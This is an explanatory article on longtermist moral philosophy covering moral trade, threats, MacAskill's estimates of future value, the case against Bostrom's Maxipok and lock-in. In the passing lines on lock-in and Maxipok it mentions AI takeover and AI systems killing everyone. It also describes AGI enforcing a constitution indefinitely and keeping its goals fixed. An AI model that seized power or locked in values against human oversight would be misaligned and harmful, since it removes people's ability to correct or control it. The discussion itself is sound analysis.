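| How they use the galaxies | Share of possible value for the bliss group | Share for the wisdom group |
|---|---|---|
| Each uses its half in its own way | 50% | 50% |
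| Both create beings who are blissful and wise, at 80% of the best on each view | 80% | 80% |
| The same, but at only 20% of the best on each view | 20% | 20% |

A compromise is worth making only if it scores above 50% on both views. Forethought doubts that many compromises would, since each view's best arrangement of matter is probably very specific. Groups that seem alike may find it hardest to trade. Two religions that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have nothing to offer each other, but either could make a deal with environmentalists who want to protect a few beautiful planets.

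If the correct view is linear, a lot depends on how many galaxies its supporters control before any trading starts. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in *N* has the right altruistic values, such people will make up about ten in *N* of those with linear preferences of any kind. For example, if one person in 1,000 has the right values, they would make up about 1% of people with linear preferences. The timing of a deal also matters, because people who are not yet rich might sign away distant galaxies for a comfortable life, but may want the galaxies too once they have all the comfort they want.

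A majority could also prevent trade by banning what a minority values. Most rich countries have banned MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might say provide some of the best experiences people can buy.

### Threats

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his galaxies. If he gives in, he loses resources, and if he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob would have preferred a world without Alice. People with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own to people who are more willing.

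Even a few threats could do great damage if people carry them out. MacAskill has estimated that bad things should count about four to ten times as much as good ones. At ten times, using 9% of all resources to carry out threats would cancel out everything good that people did with the other 91%. If bad things counted 100 times as much, 1% would be enough. Forethought works through how likely a mostly great future is, given trade, on different views of the good:

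| View of the good | Nobody carries out threats | Threats use up a small but significant share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Low limit on value, bads subtracted from goods first, bads not much weightier | Likely | Likely |
| The same, but bads much weightier | Likely | Unlikely |
| Separate limits for goods and bads | Likely | Unlikely, and possibly worse than extinction |
| Linear | Unlikely unless a good compromise exists | Unlikely, especially if bads are much weightier |

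A commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubted that the future will contain vast numbers of miserable lives, because people whose lives are worse than nothing could end them. The commenter made an exception for suffering that someone creates as a threat. Digital minds whose owners don't let them switch themselves off seem to be another exception.

Nobody knows how large the danger from threats is. Very little public work exists, partly because researchers worry that explaining how threats work will encourage people to make them. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't looked into the danger closely. They think preventing threats is worth a lot of effort, but they aren't sure everyone would agree to a legal system that could do it.

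### How much of its potential the future will realise

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% after hearing some of the arguments for convergence and trade, then settled on 5–10% after studying them in more depth. In the summary he adds the large caveat that this leaves aside the risk of futures full of suffering. The figures are one person's guesses, and they are subject to all the difficulties of putting different moral views on one scale.

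MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, uses figures like these to argue that improving the future is a bigger problem than making sure there is one. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and would then achieve 10% of the possible value. The expected loss from falling short is

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72,

and the expected loss from not surviving is

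0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02,

which is 36 times smaller. ("Not surviving" here includes a takeover by AI systems that create nothing of value.) One commenter thought the post far too optimistic about survival because of the danger from AI, and another disputed this. If the chance of survival were only 10%, the two losses would be equal.

A bigger problem isn't necessarily a better one to work on. MacAskill says that if his argument fails, it will be because nobody can do much to raise the 10%. He adds that people were once just as doubtful about work on AI safety and pandemics.

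### Bostrom's rule

If he is right, longtermists have been following a misleading rule. Bostrom's rule, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which he defined as any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi summarise the case against the rule from their paper *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026).

They describe a world in which terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero. It would also lock in authoritarian control and reduce diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts. Maxipok favours the government. To see what this leaves out, let *P* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if we do. An act *x* then changes the expected value, compared with doing nothing (*b*),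 by

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

The first part comes from making catastrophe less likely, and the second from changing how good a surviving future is. For the world government, with *K*_b set at 1, this is

(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

Founding the government therefore does more harm than good. It would be worth having only if the risk it removed were above 5%.

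Maxipok would still be a good guide if nearly every possible future were either almost worthless or almost the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. On that assumption, there are no futures that are simply 5% worse than the best. They consider three arguments for it:

- Any decent civilisation might drift towards the best one, as a planet's gravity pulls in whatever comes close enough.
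- Value might have a low limit, which nearly every surviving civilisation would approach.
- The best use of resources might be so much better than the rest that only futures devoted to it are worth much.

They answer the first argument by imagining an immortal dictator who learns what is good and doesn't care. A low limit on value makes Dichotomy plausible only if badness has a low limit too, because otherwise bad futures could be anywhere from slightly bad to appalling. They are agnostic about the third argument, but think it wouldn't be enough even if it were correct. If the best use of resources is 1,000 times as good as any other, and the people who favour it control 30% of the galaxies, the future achieves about 30% of its potential, which is neither nearly worthless nor nearly perfect. Raising their share to 31% would improve the future without changing existential risk.

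One commenter on *Against Maxipok* objected that a rule of thumb can't be false, only more or less useful than other rules. Bostrom had called Maxipok a rule of thumb at best, though the commenter granted that Bostrom sometimes argued for something stronger. The commenter also defended a weaker form of Dichotomy, which holds that most of the ways society could permanently go wrong would leave it with less than a tenth of the value it could have had. Most of these failures would then count as existential catastrophes, and following Maxipok would usually be right. The world-government case can't rule this out, because it simply assumes the 5% loss. In practice, governments would find it much easier to recognise a bioweapon than to tell whether a constitution would make the next billion years 5% worse.

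Another commenter argued that dividing up resources could support Maxipok. Suppose space contains a million independent territories, each with a 1% chance of finding the best use of its resources. The share that succeed would almost always be within a few hundredths of a percentage point of 1%, so nearly all surviving futures would be equally good, and we could influence only whether we survive. This is correct if the territories are independent. But they would all have been settled from Earth, and a change in the values or laws that settlers took with them could raise or lower the chance of success in every territory.

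### How a choice could become permanent

A small improvement matters to the far future only if it lasts. Someone might defend Maxipok by saying that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects, since later generations can undo everything else. Forethought replies that this would instead support a rule of preventing the end of all civilisation that began with humans. If AI systems killed everyone and built their own civilisation, that civilisation would still have begun with humans, so the rule would give no long-term reason to prevent this.

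The main reply is that lock-in, where society enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, is at least as likely as extinction this century. Regimes have always ended eventually, partly because rulers die and their successors want different things. MacAskill and Assadi think that might change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. A government could give an AGI a constitution to enforce. The AGI could keep copies of itself in many places and check its current goals against the original version, so that they never drifted. A dictator wouldn't need AGI at the start, because ten years in power might be long enough to find a way of holding on for another twenty, and AGI might arrive in that time.

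Settling space could also make choices permanent. Stars are so far apart that a group holding a star system could probably defend it against a much stronger attacker. Whoever claimed a system first might then keep both the system and their values for ever. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* gives MacAskill's estimate that events this century will resolve about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, about how valuable the future will be. He expects most of that third to come from events other than extinction or an AI takeover.

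These are forecasts about institutions that nobody has built, and nobody has tested whether software can keep the same goal for even a thousand years. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* pointed out that an AI ruler would keep learning about the world. New evidence could change how it understood the concepts in its constitution, and therefore what it was trying to do, even if the wording stayed the same, just as courts have found many new meanings in old constitutions. But such a change would not necessarily restore a lost opportunity, because the people who wanted something different might no longer exist.

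### What to do before anyone agrees

The case for putting survival first is strongest if people are likely to agree eventually. *Should we expect moral convergence?* compares two possibilities. If a surviving civilisation has a 50% chance of finding and creating the best future, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point raises the chance of that future by half a percentage point. If it has only a one in a billion chance, the same cut raises it by one in 100 billion, and spreading better values would probably do more. Survival is also easier to cooperate on. The United States, China and Russia might all agree not to end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values should last for ever. In practice the two aims may overlap. A forum commenter, jackva, objected to a public debate about choosing between them, arguing that few projects predictably serve only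 one.

Another policy is to steer the world towards your own best guess about value, gaining as much power as you can along the way. Forethought argues that this policy doesn't follow even if nobody else will ever share your values. Suppose you hold a billionth of the world's power, and the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be if you held all of it. Multiplying your power by 100 gains you about one part in a million. Now suppose that many people would come to agree with you, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the survivors would achieve 10% of the possible value. Cutting the risk by one in 100,000 gains just as much. If $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, as Greaves and MacAskill guessed for AI, that cut would cost about $5 million, which seems within reach of a successful career. So if the two cases seem equally likely and equally important, you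 have no good reason to prefer seeking power. Alarmingly, the answer would be different for someone who could realistically become a dictator.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to the idea that a theorist can work out the best future. It criticises saturationism, MacAskill's later proposal that a life adds less value the more lives there are like it. MacAskill introduced this partly to avoid the conclusion that we should fill the universe with copies of one excellent life. The institute, which trains people who build AI, agrees that variety matters but thinks a formula leaves out the reason. Following John Stuart Mill, it argues that people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways and arguing about the results, so nobody can calculate the answer in advance. This is a good reason not to impose a formula on everyone. But people can keep experimenting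 only if nobody locks in a single way of life, and preventing that still requires judging some futures better than others.

Dispersing power is one way to prevent it. Suppose one person in 100 has the right values, and that because of trade, the value of the future rises with the square root of the share of power such people hold. If everyone has equal power, the people with the right values hold 1% of it and achieve 10% of the possible value. If one person chosen at random rules the world, there is a 1% chance of achieving all the possible value, so the expected value is 1% of it. People who seek power probably also have worse values than average.

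MacAskill is nevertheless torn about this. If value is linear, trade achieves less and the advantage of dispersing power may disappear. In reply to comments on his post, he added that concentrated power could even be better if a great future requires getting many things right at once. If five decisions each have an even chance of going well, five groups deciding independently will get them all right one time in 32. A single ruler who is either wise about everything or wrong about everything will do so half the time. That calculation assumes a ruler is as likely to be wise as not, which the history of dictators gives strong reason to reject. It also ignores how bad the future could be if the ruler is wrong.

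The remaining policy is to wait. Ord and MacAskill have both proposed a long reflection, a period in which humanity, once it has made itself safe from catastrophe, works out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a thousand years of thinking would take up only about a millionth of that time. MacAskill now speaks more broadly of "viatopia", a condition in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish and society can still steer towards whatever turns out to be best. Forethought suggests some early steps, including a temporary ban on claiming or settling space, treaties that lapse unless countries renew them, and international agreements to slow the development of AGI.

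A long reflection wouldn't need to end in agreement, because people could act on their own conclusions with their share of the galaxies and trade over the rest. But it would be useful only if people argued freely, and a thousand years under one set of institutions might make them think alike for reasons unrelated to truth. Delaying space settlement would also require an authority strong enough to stop anyone from leaving, and that authority could use its power to lock in its own values.
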